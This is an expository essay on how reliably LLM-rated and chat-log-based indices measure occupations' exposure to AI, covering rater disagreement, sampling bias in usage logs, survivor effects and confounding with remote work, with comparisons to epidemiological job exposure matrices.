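Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, had three newer models apply the rubric from *GPTs are GPTs* to the same O\*NET tasks. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) identifies the models as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. Their average exposure scores ranged from 0.14 to 0.51, a 3.6-fold difference, and they agreed on only 57% to 73% of the task labels. In the original 2023 exercise, GPT-4 and human raters agreed 66% of the time, so the newer models agree with one another about as well as GPT-4 agreed with people.

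The differences grow when researchers count highly exposed occupations. One model put 3% of occupations in that class and another put 51%, according to *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, which Yin's university, Northwestern, published to summarize the study. Accountants scored high with Claude 4.5 and much lower with Gemini 2.5.

Yin and colleagues then ran the same regressions with each model's scores. For individual workers, the size of the estimated effect varied 2.4-fold. For counties, the estimate was a statistically significant loss of jobs with one model's scores and a small, non-significant gain with another's.

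Estimates can differ in size partly because models score exposure on different scales. Suppose employment fell by five points more among payroll clerks than among roofers. If one model scores the clerks 0.6 and the roofers 0.1, the slope is −1 point for each 0.1 of exposure. If another scores them 0.3 and 0.05, the slope is −2 points, although the gap in employment is the same. Researchers can avoid this by ranking or standardising the scores.

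Units can't explain a change of sign, but the county results conflict less than they seem to, because an insignificant gain may be compatible with a modest loss. Yin writes in a column for policymakers, IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), that one model's scores predicted employment gains, a stronger claim than the result supports. Yin also gives 14% and 51% as shares of occupations with high exposure, whereas the university's summary gives them as the average share of a job's tasks.

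According to the university's summary, the models' rankings of occupations barely correlate, but other teams have found much closer agreement. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* scores tasks by whether AI could learn them through reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with a reward for success). Three models' scores correlated at 0.87 to 0.90 across tasks, and two of them each correlated at about 0.97 with the third across occupations. In *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), fourteen models rated Chinese job advertisements. The reliability of a single model's ratings, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.81 for exposure to LLMs but 0.57 for how far AI complements people. Agreement therefore seems to depend on the question as well as the models.

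### Nine raters for British jobs

Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, investigated which parts of the rating process cause the disagreement. They started from the British Skills and Employment Surveys, in which workers say how important each of 44 tasks is in their job. Nine models rated each task separately for 25 groups of occupations, 1,100 combinations in all. Five came from OpenAI, three from Google and one from the Chinese GLM family.

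The models gave a probability for each of the four exposure classes rather than a single label, and the time-saving threshold was 25% instead of 50%. The researchers then weighted the ratings by each worker's own answers about importance, so two people in the same occupation can have different scores.

To compare the sources of disagreement, they changed one thing at a time and calculated how reliably a single rating reproduced the order of the 1,100 combinations:

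| What differed between ratings | Reliability of one rating |
|---|---|
| Random seed only (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 0.96 |
| Random seed only (GPT-4o) | 0.89 |
| Wording of the prompt (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.85 |
| Version of OpenAI's model | 0.84 |
| Version of Google's model | 0.75 |
| Company that made the model | 0.76 |

Running the same model again changes the results little, so a team that reports stable results from repeated runs has checked only the smallest source of disagreement. Switching between versions of Google's model changed the ranking as much as switching between companies' models did.

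The models agreed much more on the order of jobs than on their level of exposure. Rank correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.92, but the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, even though average exposure varied only from 0.29 to 0.46. A fixed cut-off in the upper tail of the scores exaggerates such differences. If scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.07, 28% of jobs would score above 0.5 with an average of 0.46, but only about 0.1% would with an average of 0.29. The percentage of jobs described as highly exposed can therefore depend more on the choice of model than on the jobs. Comparing the top fifth of occupations with the rest is safer because it uses only their order.

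The design of the rubric also matters. Henseke and colleagues had one model use both the original rubric, which asks for a single label, and the new one. The two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.57, lower than the correlation between any two of the nine models. The original rubric was also worse at predicting which workers reported using AI. In a randomly chosen pair of one AI user and one non-user, the user has the higher score 69% of the time with the original rubric and 73% with the new one. Part of the disagreement that Yin and colleagues found may therefore come from forcing a mixed task into one class.

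Raising the threshold from 25% to 50% cut the share of jobs above 0.5 from 29% to 4%, but the task ranking changed little (rank correlation 0.90).

### What averaging can't remove

Averaging several models' ratings is an obvious response to disagreement. Henseke and colleagues show how far it can help by splitting a rating into four parts:

*G*(*r*) = *G*\* + *b* + *δ*(*r*) + *u*(*r*)

*G*(*r*) is the rating that model *r* gives to a task in an occupation, and *G*\* is the true exposure. The other terms are errors. *u*(*r*) is noise specific to one model and one task, including random variation between runs. *δ*(*r*) is a systematic tendency of the model, which it may share with others from the same company or of the same version. *b* is an error that every model makes.

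Suppose the true score for a payroll task is 0.5, but all the models have learned from articles that say AI will soon take over payroll, and this raises their ratings by 0.2. One company's models add another 0.05, a second company's subtract 0.05, and each rating also has random noise. The average of many ratings from both companies will be close to 0.7. Adding models reduces the random noise in that average but doesn't bring it closer to 0.5.

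In the British ratings, about three quarters of the variation came from differences between combinations of task and occupation, and a quarter from differences between models. Of that quarter, 72% was noise specific to one model and one combination, 17% came from model versions and 11% from companies. The formula for averages of survey respondents also applies here, so one rating has a reliability of 0.75 and the average of nine has a reliability of 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25/9), or 0.96.

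The reliability of 0.96 measures how closely the models agree, not how accurate their average is. Any error the models share is included in the three quarters of the variation that looks like real differences between tasks. If a third of that variation were shared error unrelated to true exposure, true differences would account for only about 64% of the variation in the nine-model average, but the reliability would still be 0.96.

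Checks against workers' own reports may not reveal an error that models and workers share, either. If public discussion leads models to overrate AI's usefulness for problem-solving, it may also lead workers to describe their problem-solving software as AI. The scores and the reports would then agree even though both were wrong. Henseke and colleagues looked for signs of this shared error but acknowledge that they could not measure it.

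Some of the results are reassuring. The index did not predict the use of automated machinery, which should have little to do with LLMs. It correlated about equally well with the human and GPT-4 versions of the 2023 scores (0.76 and 0.75), so its agreement with earlier work does not depend on a model having rated the occupations. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because people read the same articles that the models learned from.

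Other results suggest that the index partly measures office work in general. Workers placed higher by half the ranking were 23 percentage points more likely to use AI software and 24 points more likely to use information-sharing technology. Among workers who used other digital tools equally, the difference in AI use fell to 15 points. Sudhanshu Rai compared the American indices with direct measures of how much mental and manual work occupations involve. He found that Felten's index and the GPT-4 scores largely measure mental work, but Webb's patent-based index does not. If Rai is right, averaging Felten's index and the GPT-4 scores would not remove this fault.

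Newer models are trained on text that describes how people already use AI. A model released in 2026 may rate email drafting as exposed because its training data describes people drafting emails with chatbots. Its score would then partly reflect adoption, even though the rubric is meant to measure capability.

Mouchel and colleagues argue that raters should work from evidence about each task instead of what a model learned in training. The index in *Who Counts as Exposed* does this by giving each model news reports and research abstracts related to the task. The added context mainly shifted the level of exposure and did little to improve the ranking. News reports may also repeat what the models learned in training, in which case the shared error would remain.

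### Pay and job adverts

How much the choice of model matters depends on the study that uses the scores. Henseke and colleagues ran two analyses with each of nine models' scores, and the results varied much more across models in one analysis than in the other.

The pay analysis assigned each of 279,709 British employees the average exposure rank of their occupation. The pay gap between more and less exposed occupations was narrower in 2023 to early 2026 than in 2022. For two occupations half the ranking apart, it narrowed by 2.0% with the nine results combined and by 1.8% to 2.3% with individual models. The choice of model accounted for about a twentieth of the uncertainty. However, the gap had already narrowed by about 2.7% between 2017–19 and 2022, so the result describes a long-running trend and does not show an effect of AI.

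All nine models at first gave the same answer for job adverts. Being half the ranking higher was associated with a fall of about 13% in an occupation's new adverts after 2022. When the researchers allowed adverts to follow a different path in occupations where people can work from home, the combined estimate became a rise of about 10%, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Seven models gave a statistically significant rise, the largest about 18%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o gave falls of about 1% or less. A researcher using only one of these models could have reported a clear increase or no change. The choice of model accounted for 98% of the uncertainty.

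This happened because the AI scores and the measure of remote work have a correlation of 0.82. Remote work accounts for about two thirds of the variation in exposure (0.82² = 0.67), and the analysis can use only the remaining third. Suppose 90% of the variation in a model's scores is common to all models and 10% is its own error. If remote work accounts for 67 points of the common part, only 23 points are left alongside the 10 points of error. The same model's error then makes up 30% of the remaining variation, up from 10%.

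Controlling for a related feature of the job can make a study's result depend more on who filled in the matrix. Leaving the feature out would be no better, because the estimated fall in job adverts would then include any effect of remote work on hiring.

### Human experts

Experts who fill in health matrices can disagree too, and the study that built the Chinese solvent matrix measured how much its two raters disagreed. But a matrix such as FINJEM gives only its experts' combined estimates, so its users can't repeat a study with each expert's own ratings, as the British study did with nine models. Disagreement among LLMs is easier to examine because using them to fill in the whole table nine times costs little.

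Like the Nordic matrix, SYN-JEM relied on experts more for the order of jobs than for the exposure values, which came from air samples. If the experts had rated jobs as highly exposed too readily, samples from those jobs would have lowered the estimated level for that category. The 2023 AI ratings have no such correction, so a lenient model produces higher scores.

Human experts can also share errors, especially if they trained together and relied on the same few measurements. New air samples can reveal these errors. For AI exposure, the closest equivalent is a record of what people ask a chatbot to do.

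### Whose conversations are in the logs

Chat logs mislead in a similar way to air samples taken only at unusual workplaces. Yin and Ogut compared the occupations in Claude's February 2026 logs with those of American workers. Enterprise traffic is what companies send to Claude through its programming interface.

| Occupations | Share of US jobs | Share of consumer conversations | Share of enterprise traffic |
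|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 3.4% | 32.3% | 51.7% |
| Education and library | 5.8% | 13.5% | 3.1% |
| Office and administrative | 11.8% | 9.4% | 17.6% |
| Food preparation and serving | 8.8% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Transport and moving goods | 8.9% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Recording more conversations gives a more precise picture of Claude's users, but those users are still not a cross-section of workers.

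The users also change. Between the logs of December 2024 and February 2026, 42% of occupations moved to a different quarter of the exposure ranking, although the two rankings correlated at 0.85. Yin and Ogut attribute much of this movement to new products such as Claude Code, a tool for programmers that Anthropic launched between those dates. They also regressed whether people had a job on exposure, using 13.1 million census records from 2015 to 2024. The estimated fall in employment after 2022 for each standard deviation of exposure was 0.12 percentage points with the earlier logs and 0.22 with the later ones, although the employment data were the same.

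### The formula for the biased estimate

Yin and Ogut derive what such a score does to an estimate. Let *E* be an occupation's true exposure and let the outcome be *Y* = *βE* + *e*, where *e* is everything else that affects it. The researcher has only a score from logs:

*S* = *λE* + *v*

Here *λ* is the amount by which the score rises for each unit of true exposure, and *v* is the part of the score that is unrelated to true exposure. If *v* is also unrelated to *e*, the covariance of *Y* and *S* is *βλ* × var(*E*), and the variance of *S* is *λ*² × var(*E*) + var(*v*). The slope is the first divided by the second. Dividing both by var(*v*), and writing *κ* for var(*E*)/var(*v*), gives

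estimated slope = *βλκ* / (*λ*²*κ* + 1)

If the platform's users mirror the workforce, *λ* is 1 and the formula reduces to ordinary shrinkage from classical error. Otherwise the slope can be too small or too large. With *κ* = 16, the results are:

| *λ* | Estimated slope as a multiple of the true one |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 1.60 |
| 0.25 | 2.00 |

The error is not classical because it depends on true exposure. It equals *S* − *E* = (*λ* − 1)*E* + *v*, so it grows with *E* whenever *λ* is above 1. This happens if occupations where AI is most useful also supply more than their share of users, as programmers do. Classical error would be equally likely to raise or lower the scores of programmers and cooks.

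Much of this distortion again comes from units, and Yin and Ogut's own regressions remove that part by measuring every score in standard deviations. The slope then equals the effect of one standard deviation of true exposure multiplied by the correlation between the score and true exposure. Under their assumptions, a standardised estimate can be too small but not too large, and it has the wrong sign only if the score falls as true exposure rises.

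The opposite signs from consumer and enterprise logs are therefore hard to explain with the formula alone. When the researchers built Massenkoff and McCrory's index from consumer conversations, exposure lowered employment by 0.08 to 0.10 points in each of three waves. With enterprise traffic, it raised employment by 0.02 to 0.06 points. But none of the enterprise estimates was statistically significant, and when the researchers used plain shares of conversations instead of the index, both sources showed losses.

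Yin and Ogut attribute the difference to the occupations of the users, because both sources use the same models and the same method of sorting conversations. But companies also use the programming interface for different kinds of work, often building Claude into software that runs without a person typing. Another possibility is that *v* is related to other causes of job loss. If programmers lost jobs after 2022 because technology firms had hired too many people during the pandemic, a score that gives programmers extra weight would be correlated with those losses.

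### Reweighting to the workforce

Since the makeup of the workforce is known, Yin and Ogut propose dividing each occupation's score by its representation in the logs, which is its share of conversations divided by its share of jobs. This ratio is 9.5 for computer occupations (32.3%/3.4%) and 0.08 for food preparation (0.7%/8.8%).

Reweighting cut the estimated employment effect by 93% for the index built from Claude's logs, from 0.139 points to 0.010, which was no longer statistically significant. The cut was 42% for Microsoft Copilot, whose users are more representative of the workforce, from 0.191 points to 0.110. Reweighting also weakened the link that Massenkoff and McCrory found between exposure and official job forecasts. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure was associated with 0.70 percentage points less forecast growth over a decade before reweighting and 0.38 points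 less after. Yin and Ogut treat the estimates before and after reweighting as the two ends of a plausible range, under an assumption about how users' tasks differ from other workers'.

An estimate can shrink because a correction removed a bias, but also because the corrected score measures exposure less accurately. Dividing by a small number magnifies any error in the score. In this invented example, every score from the logs is the true exposure multiplied by representation, plus an error of 0.05:

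| Occupation | True exposure | Representation | Score from logs | Reweighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developer | 0.60 | 9.5 | 5.75 | 0.61 |
| Payroll clerk | 0.60 | 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Cook | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.058 | 0.73 |

Reweighting correctly brings the clerk's exposure back close to the developer's, but it also makes the cook look the most exposed of the three. Something similar may have happened in the real data, where the most exposed occupations after reweighting were customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers. The first two are plausible, but cashiers are less so.

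The correction also assumes that an occupation's score rises in proportion to its share of conversations. Yin and Ogut describe Massenkoff and McCrory's index in this way, but in the published formula, a task's appearances beyond 100 do not raise the score. Who uses Claude still affects the index by changing which tasks reach 100 appearances. Dividing the whole score by representation probably corrects too much, so the 93% and the fall from 0.70 to 0.38 are better read as upper limits on the bias from occupations than as measurements of it.

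The case against relying on one platform holds even without reweighting. Yin and Ogut related job forecasts to each platform's raw scores and found that an increase of one standard deviation in the Copilot score went with 1.50 points less forecast job growth, while the same increase in the ChatGPT score went with 1.74 points more. The ChatGPT figure is crude because OpenAI's data distinguish only a few broad groups of occupations. But workers' own reports of AI use in the Real-Time Population Survey went with 1.67 points more growth, also the opposite sign to the published index.

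### Which task a conversation belongs to

Sorting conversations into tasks adds a different error. Bick and colleagues compared their survey of workers with published data from Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot on how AI use is spread across O\*NET's work activities. Every pairwise correlation among the four sources was below 0.4.

They argue that much of the disagreement arises because an O\*NET task combines an activity with its purpose in a particular job, while the software that sorts conversations uses only the text. If a payroll clerk asks a chatbot to tidy a letter about deductions, the software may file the request under "Edit written materials or documents", a task that belongs to editors. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations are filed in this category, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O\*NET lists the task. The ten largest categories account for 46% to 61%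 of AI use in the logs, compared with 22% in the survey.

Even if every conversation were matched to the right task, conversation counts would not measure adoption rates. Bick and colleagues express the number of conversations about a task as the product of the task's share of all work, the share of that work in which people use AI, and the number of conversations each use takes. Suppose people use AI for 40% of both email drafting and software repair. Email drafting makes up 5% of all work and takes one conversation per use, while software repair makes up 1% and takes 20. Software repair then produces four times as many conversations, although adoption is the same. The companies also count differently, since OpenAI treats each message as a conversation and Anthropic treats a whole exchange as one.

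Low correlations show that the sources disagree, but not that the survey is right. The survey asked each worker about only ten tasks, and it misses AI that workers don't recognise. The users of the three products may also do different work. The evidence that generic categories absorb too many conversations is stronger, because it comes from comparing the logs with O\*NET's list of which occupations do which tasks.

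Sorting errors also affect the figures that Yin and Ogut use for reweighting. Claude's logs don't record users' occupations, so the 32% for computer occupations is the share of conversations that match those occupations' tasks. If a payroll clerk asks Claude to write a spreadsheet macro, her conversation may count toward computer occupations. Some of the apparent surplus of programmers may therefore be office workers whose requests look like programming, and dividing by representation would wrongly treat them as programmers.

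### Ratings fitted to logs

Some researchers combine ratings and logs in the hope that each will correct the other. *Who Counts as Exposed* weights its seven models so that their combined scores match Claude usage as closely as possible. Only 7.6% of the tasks had recorded usage above the threshold, so tasks without usage counted for less in the fitting when the models suggested that AI could do them. Even so, the fitting favoured the model with the lowest ratings, because most of the usage values were zero.

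Fitting the scores to Claude usage also moved exposure towards legal, financial and analytical work and towards better-paid occupations. This would be right if AI really were more useful there, but one would also expect it if the scores simply reflected the habits of Claude's users. The builders therefore also publish a version without the fitting.

The ratings and the logs are not independent sources either. Massenkoff and McCrory's usage measure, which supplied the target values, leaves out tasks that GPT-4 rated as unexposed. An index fitted to it therefore inherits some of GPT-4's mistakes, even though GPT-4 is not one of the seven models.

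## When do errors depend on the outcome or follow other features of the job?

The experts who rated Finnish jobs for silica dust did not know which miners would later develop lung cancer, so their errors could not depend on who fell ill. When workers report their own exposure, their health can affect their answers. People with back pain tend to overrate how physically demanding their work is, according to *Cumulative physical workload and mobility limitations in middle-aged men and women*. For this reason, *Occupational physical activity, all-cause mortality and incidence of cardiovascular diseases* used a matrix to study three Italian cohorts, although earlier research on one of them had relied on self-reports.

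An AI exposure index has the same protection only if nothing about the outcome influenced the scores and the outcome doesn't change which occupation a worker is recorded under.

### Asking about AI and worries in one survey

Some studies ask the same people about their AI use and about its possible effects. *Work Design and Multidimensional AI Threat as Predictors of Workplace AI Adoption* (2026) asked employees whether they used AI tools and whether they felt AI threatened their skills and status. *Associations of artificial intelligence use at work with psychological distress* (2026) asked American workers how many tasks they used AI for and how satisfied they were with life. A rise of one standard deviation in AI tasks was associated with 0.10 standard deviations more satisfaction, or 0.11 after adjusting for personal characteristics, occupation and telework. These adjustments can't remove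 an error that comes from the respondent. For example, cheerful people might overreport their AI tasks and also rate their lives more highly.

Suppose 40% of workers use AI, whether or not they worry about their jobs. In a survey, worried users all remember their AI use, but a quarter of the other users forget about the AI in their email program and report no use. The survey then records 40% use among worried workers and 30% among the rest, which gives an odds ratio of 1.56 when the true ratio is 1. If instead a quarter of the worried users deny using AI because their employer runs the survey, and all the other users report it, the odds ratio is 0.64.

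Averaging the answers by occupation doesn't remove the error. If true adoption is 40% among both payroll clerks and nurses, but 80% of the clerks worry about their jobs and only 20% of the nurses do, the forgetful version of the survey would report 38% adoption among clerks and 32% among nurses. The more worried occupation would seem to use more AI. Taking the adoption rates from a separate survey wouldn't help, since the clerks in that survey would be worried too. The distortion is probably modest in practice, because real adoption rates differ between occupations by tens of percentage points.

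### Raters trained on news about AI

Scores from LLM raters don't depend on how workers feel, but their errors can still depend on the outcome, because the models learn from text that includes reports of AI's effects. Suppose writers and accountants both have a true exposure of 0.5. Writers lose 10% of their jobs because advertisers cut their budgets, accountants lose none, and newspapers blame AI for the writers' losses. A model trained on those articles rates writers at 0.7 and accountants at 0.5. A researcher then finds that each extra 0.1 of exposure goes with 5% fewer jobs, although AI caused none of the losses.

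Articles about an occupation that is thriving despite AI could lower its exposure score. This kind of error exaggerates the job losses linked to AI exposure, though no study seems to have measured by how much.

This risk is small for the 2023 ratings, because the raters finished before most of the employment changes that economists now study. It grows with every new model. The raters in *Who Counts as Exposed* also receive recent news passages, but the releases are dated, so a researcher can choose scores that predate the outcome. For a study of employment since 2022, older ratings may be preferable even if newer models assess AI's abilities more accurately.

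Comparing old and new ratings wouldn't show whether knowledge of job losses had biased the new ones. If scores rose most in occupations that lost jobs, news of the losses might have influenced the new raters, or AI might have improved most at the work it was replacing.

### Workers who leave the occupation

People in work are healthier than the general population, which epidemiologists call the healthy worker effect. *Quantification of the healthy worker effect* found that mortality among working Danish electricians was 40% lower than in the general population. Electricians who left the workforce had higher mortality, and those who had been on long-term sick leave or unemployed seldom returned to the trade. Adjusting for social circumstances and illness narrowed the gap only slightly, but choosing a more comparable reference group and allowing for a time lag narrowed it much more.

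Comparing workers with one another avoids part of the healthy-worker bias, as *Metalworking fluids and cancer mortality in a US autoworker cohort (1941–2015)* explains. But the workers least sensitive to a hazard stay longest and accumulate the most exposure, so the hazard looks safer than it is. Studies also miss people who left before becoming eligible. The autoworker study included only people who had worked at least three years.

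AI can produce a similar survivor effect in pay data. Suppose a firm employs ten payroll clerks, five at $20 an hour and five at $30, and replaces three of the lower-paid clerks with software. Average pay rises from $25 to about $27, although nobody got a raise.

Displaced workers can also distort the figures for the occupation they move to. Suppose there are 1,000 payroll clerks and 1,000 delivery drivers, and 100 of the clerks lose their jobs to AI and become drivers. The following year, 20% of these new drivers lose their jobs, compared with 5% of all other workers.

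| Occupation | Job loss by current occupation | Job loss by occupation before AI |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll clerks | 45 of 900 (5.0%) | 65 of 1,000 (6.5%) |
| Delivery drivers | 70 of 1,100 (6.4%) | 50 of 1,000 (5.0%) |

When workers are grouped by current occupation, AI appears to protect clerks, because the people it harmed are now counted as drivers. *Artificial Intelligence and Workers' Well-Being* (Giuntella, König and Stella, 2023) avoided this problem in a German survey covering 2000 to 2020 by scoring people on their first occupation. This adds ordinary error, because someone's first job may be a poor guide to the work they do fifteen years later. For studies of generative AI, an occupation recorded shortly before ChatGPT's release is a better compromise.

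Controlling for job tenure instead can also bias the results. *Confounding and the healthy worker survivor effect*, a review of 16 studies of medical radiation workers, found that only three tried to deal with the survivor effect. All three adjusted for length of employment as if it were a fixed characteristic, although past exposure can affect whether a worker stays. If AI shortens some clerks' careers, holding tenure constant removes part of the effect under study. It can also introduce new bias by comparing clerks who kept their jobs through a round of layoffs with drivers who never faced one.

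*Healthy worker hire and survivor effects* used g-estimation on a cohort of medical radiation workers. The method subtracts different possible effect sizes from people's outcomes and picks the size that leaves the remaining outcome unrelated to current exposure among people with the same history. This requires a record of exposure in each period, which an AI index with one score for all years doesn't provide.

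### One score for junior and senior workers

Researchers often compare young and older workers in the same occupation. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measures how employment of 22- to 25-year-olds changed relative to that of 30- to 49-year-olds, and whether that change differed in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The comparison removes shocks that affect all ages in an occupation equally. But both age groups get the same exposure score, even if the younger workers do different tasks or use AI more.

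In the next example, using AI adds 10 percentage points to any worker's risk of job loss. The shared score reflects average adoption across two age groups of equal size. This average is 65% in exposed occupations and 25% in others, a gap of 40 points.

| | Adoption in exposed occupations | Adoption in others | Extra job loss in exposed occupations | Estimated effect of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
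| Juniors | 80% | 20% | 6 points | 15 points |
| Seniors | 50% | 30% | 2 points | 5 points |

AI now seems three times as harmful to juniors as to seniors. Using the same score for both groups can also hide a real difference. Suppose AI use raises the risk of job loss by 20 percentage points for juniors and 10 for seniors, but the gap in adoption between exposed and other occupations is only 20 points among juniors and 40 among seniors. Job loss is then four points higher in exposed occupations for both groups, so AI seems to affect them equally.

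Health researchers handle such differences by giving each group its own column. The Finnish matrix in *Development and Validation of a Job Exposure Matrix for Physical Risk Factors* gives separate values for men and women across 348 job titles. Solovieva and colleagues did the same for stress at work, but combined men and women where an occupation had too few of one sex and no similar occupation to merge with. They required at least ten respondents per average. With the American adoption figures, estimates using averages of ten respondents would recover only about two thirds of the true slope, so an AI matrix with a column for each age group would need a large survey.

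It is unclear how much age matters in practice. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, age, sex, race and education together did little to improve predictions of who uses AI, but that result covers all occupations, not just the most exposed.

### When the score is right

Confounding can bias a study even when every score is correct. It happens when exposed occupations differ from others in some way that also affects the outcome, so a better index does not solve it.

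Interest rates are one possible confounder, since they rose in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, found that occupations with high AI exposure are on average less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to them but has little AI exposure. Higher rates should therefore have hurt the less exposed occupations more and made AI's effect look smaller. But the available data on interest-rate sensitivity cover only broad occupations and don't separate young workers from older ones. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026) cites an estimate by Tucker that monetary policy accounts for up to a quarter of a 12.4% fall in employment among 22- to 24-year-olds.

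Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that when they controlled for firm-wide changes, the decline among young workers in exposed occupations became significant only in 2024. They attribute the earlier declines at least partly to other causes.

### Remote work and junior hiring

Remote work is a stronger rival explanation because it spread through mostly the same occupations as AI. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) tested both explanations together using résumé records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. It took AI exposure from the *GPTs are GPTs* ratings and measured remote work as the share of an occupation's adverts in 2021–22 that offered it. The two measures have a rank correlation of 0.77.

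They argue that remote work makes juniors harder to supervise and slows their learning, so firms prefer experienced people. The table shows the change in the junior share of new hires from 2023 onwards, in percentage points per standard deviation of exposure. One analysis compares detailed occupations within states or regions, and the other compares broad occupations within firms.

| Exposure | By state, on its own | By state, with the other | By firm, on its own | By firm, with the other |
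|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote work | −1.69 | −1.42 | −1.88 | −1.57 |
| AI | −1.34 | −0.41 | −1.59 | −0.45 |

Each exposure seems to explain the decline on its own, but when both are included, remote work keeps most of its effect and AI loses more than two thirds of its effect. The British analysis of job adverts by Henseke and colleagues was similarly sensitive to remote work. Lambert and Schindler's result held when they left out any one major group of occupations, and the remote-work effect was larger than the AI effect in 21 of 24 tests with other combinations of measures. The gap in starting pay between senior and junior hires widened with exposure to remote work but not with exposure to AI.

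### Why a noisy score can lose to an accurate one

When a regression includes two related exposures, it tends to attribute the effect of the one measured with more error to the other. Lambert and Schindler simulated a world in which AI was the only cause and the error in its score varied as much as true exposure did. The simulation wrongly attributed the effect to remote work only 4.8% of the time, so they consider it very unlikely that error in the AI score explains the apparent effect of remote work.

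A simple calculation leaves more room for doubt. Suppose only true AI exposure affects hiring, with an effect of *β* per standard deviation, and its correlation with remote work is *ρ*. Let *ω* be the reliability of the AI score, meaning the share of its variation that reflects true exposure. If the rest is random, a regression on both measures gives

slope on the AI score = *β*√*ω* × (1 − *ρ*²) / (1 − *ωρ*²)

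slope on remote work = *βρ* × (1 − *ω*) / (1 − *ωρ*²)

With *β* = −1.86, *ρ* = 0.91 and *ω* = 0.52, the slopes are −0.40 and −1.43, almost the same as the published −0.41 and −1.42 in the analysis by state. Entered separately, the two measures would have slopes of −1.34 and −1.69, which also match the published figures. The published slopes could therefore arise even if remote work had no effect.

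A reliability of 0.52 is plausible because beta explains only 40% of the variation in AI adoption between occupations. A correlation of 0.91 is harder to accept, because true AI exposure would have to correlate with remote work much more strongly than the AI scores do. Researchers could check the correlation by comparing remote work with actual AI adoption rates across occupations.

*Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, an article in the economics newsletter Forked Lightning, describes the pattern behind the result. Junior hiring fell more in jobs such as law, which rank higher on remote work than on AI exposure, than in jobs such as reception, which rank higher on AI exposure. But receptionists rarely use generative AI despite their high exposure score, so we would expect a smaller fall among them whether the cause was remote work or actual AI use.

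Lambert and Schindler also studied firms that had offered remote jobs in 2021–22. These firms later reduced the junior share of their hires and adverts by 0.97 to 1.33 percentage points more than firms with a similar mix of occupations. Lambert and Schindler had no equivalent record of which firms used AI. This matters because firms that took up remote-work technology during the pandemic were later more likely to invest in AI, according to research by Gregor Schubert that Forked Lightning cites.

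Timing is better evidence against AI as the main cause. By 2025 the junior share of hires was 8 to 11 points below its 2019 level, and about five points of that fall came before ChatGPT's release. Axios' *The career ladder's disappearing rung* (2026) reports an estimate, accounting for AI exposure, that remote work explains about 64% of the rise in youth unemployment since the pandemic. But *You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper, found that hiring of young workers in exposed industries changed immediately after ChatGPT appeared, although some of its estimates also show shifts around the start of the pandemic. Lambert and Schindler don't claim to rule out large effects of AI, and their results cover only the relative hiring of juniors and seniors up to 2025.

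### Thinking jobs and safer workplaces

AI scores also rise with the amount of thinking a job involves. *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* (Rai, 2026) compares three indices across 773 occupations. Felten's index correlates at 0.85 with an index of cognitive ability and at −0.91 with one of manual ability. The GPT-4 ratings correlate with them at 0.70 and −0.83. Occupations that score higher on either AI index pay better, but among occupations with similar cognitive content, those with higher scores pay less. Adjusting for cognitive content also almost eliminated a pay trend from before ChatGPT that had seemed to anticipate AI.

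Webb's patent index is nearly unrelated to Felten's index and the GPT-4 ratings and only weakly correlated with cognitive content (0.13), and its link with pay didn't reverse. But it predicts adoption less well than Felten's index does, so this doesn't make it a better measure of exposure to generative AI. Felten's index and the GPT-4 ratings correlate strongly with cognitive content, which doesn't show that they are wrong, because LLMs mainly do cognitive work and an accurate index of exposure to them should have the same correlation. The correlation does make it hard to separate AI's effects from anything else that happens to office workers.

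Working conditions also vary with exposure scores. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous*, a study by Siyi Yu, measured them by combining 21 O\*NET items on hazards, unpleasant surroundings, repetition and lack of discretion. Among similar kinds of occupations, a GPT-4 score one standard deviation higher went with conditions that were 0.34 standard deviations better. Adjusting for physical demands reduced this association to 0.09, and adding education, training and pay changed it little. With Felten's index, an association of 0.19 remained after all the adjustments. Yu cautions that the adjustments are descriptive and don't show what caused the association.

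Such differences could make AI look good for health. Suppose 30% of people in physically hard jobs have back pain, compared with 10% of others, and AI has no effect on pain. If 20% of highly exposed workers and 60% of less exposed workers have physically hard jobs, then 14% of the highly exposed workers have back pain, compared with 22% of the others, and AI would seem to prevent more than a third of cases.

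### When the columns of a matrix move together

Epidemiologists face the same difficulty when workers breathe several substances at once. Gamble and colleagues describe a Canadian study in which the rise in lung cancer with diesel exposure disappeared after adjustment for smoking, second-hand smoke, asbestos and silica. In a study of American miners, risk rose with diesel exposure only after adjustment for smoking, when miners in the most exposed quarter had about three times the risk. The study's researchers thought that the most exposed men smoked less, which had hidden the harm. Gamble and colleagues replied that current smoking was unrelated to diesel exposure in the study as a whole, and that the adjustment had therefore created the trend. IARC classified diesel exhaust as a cause of cancer in June 2012.

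One solution is to study workplaces where the exposure of interest is high and the others are low. The miners were useful because they breathed a lot of diesel exhaust and few other substances that cause lung cancer. For AI, researchers would want occupations with high AI exposure and little remote work. Receptionists and bank tellers seem to qualify, but only 8% of receptionists and 18% of bank tellers use generative AI, so researchers can learn little about its effects from them.

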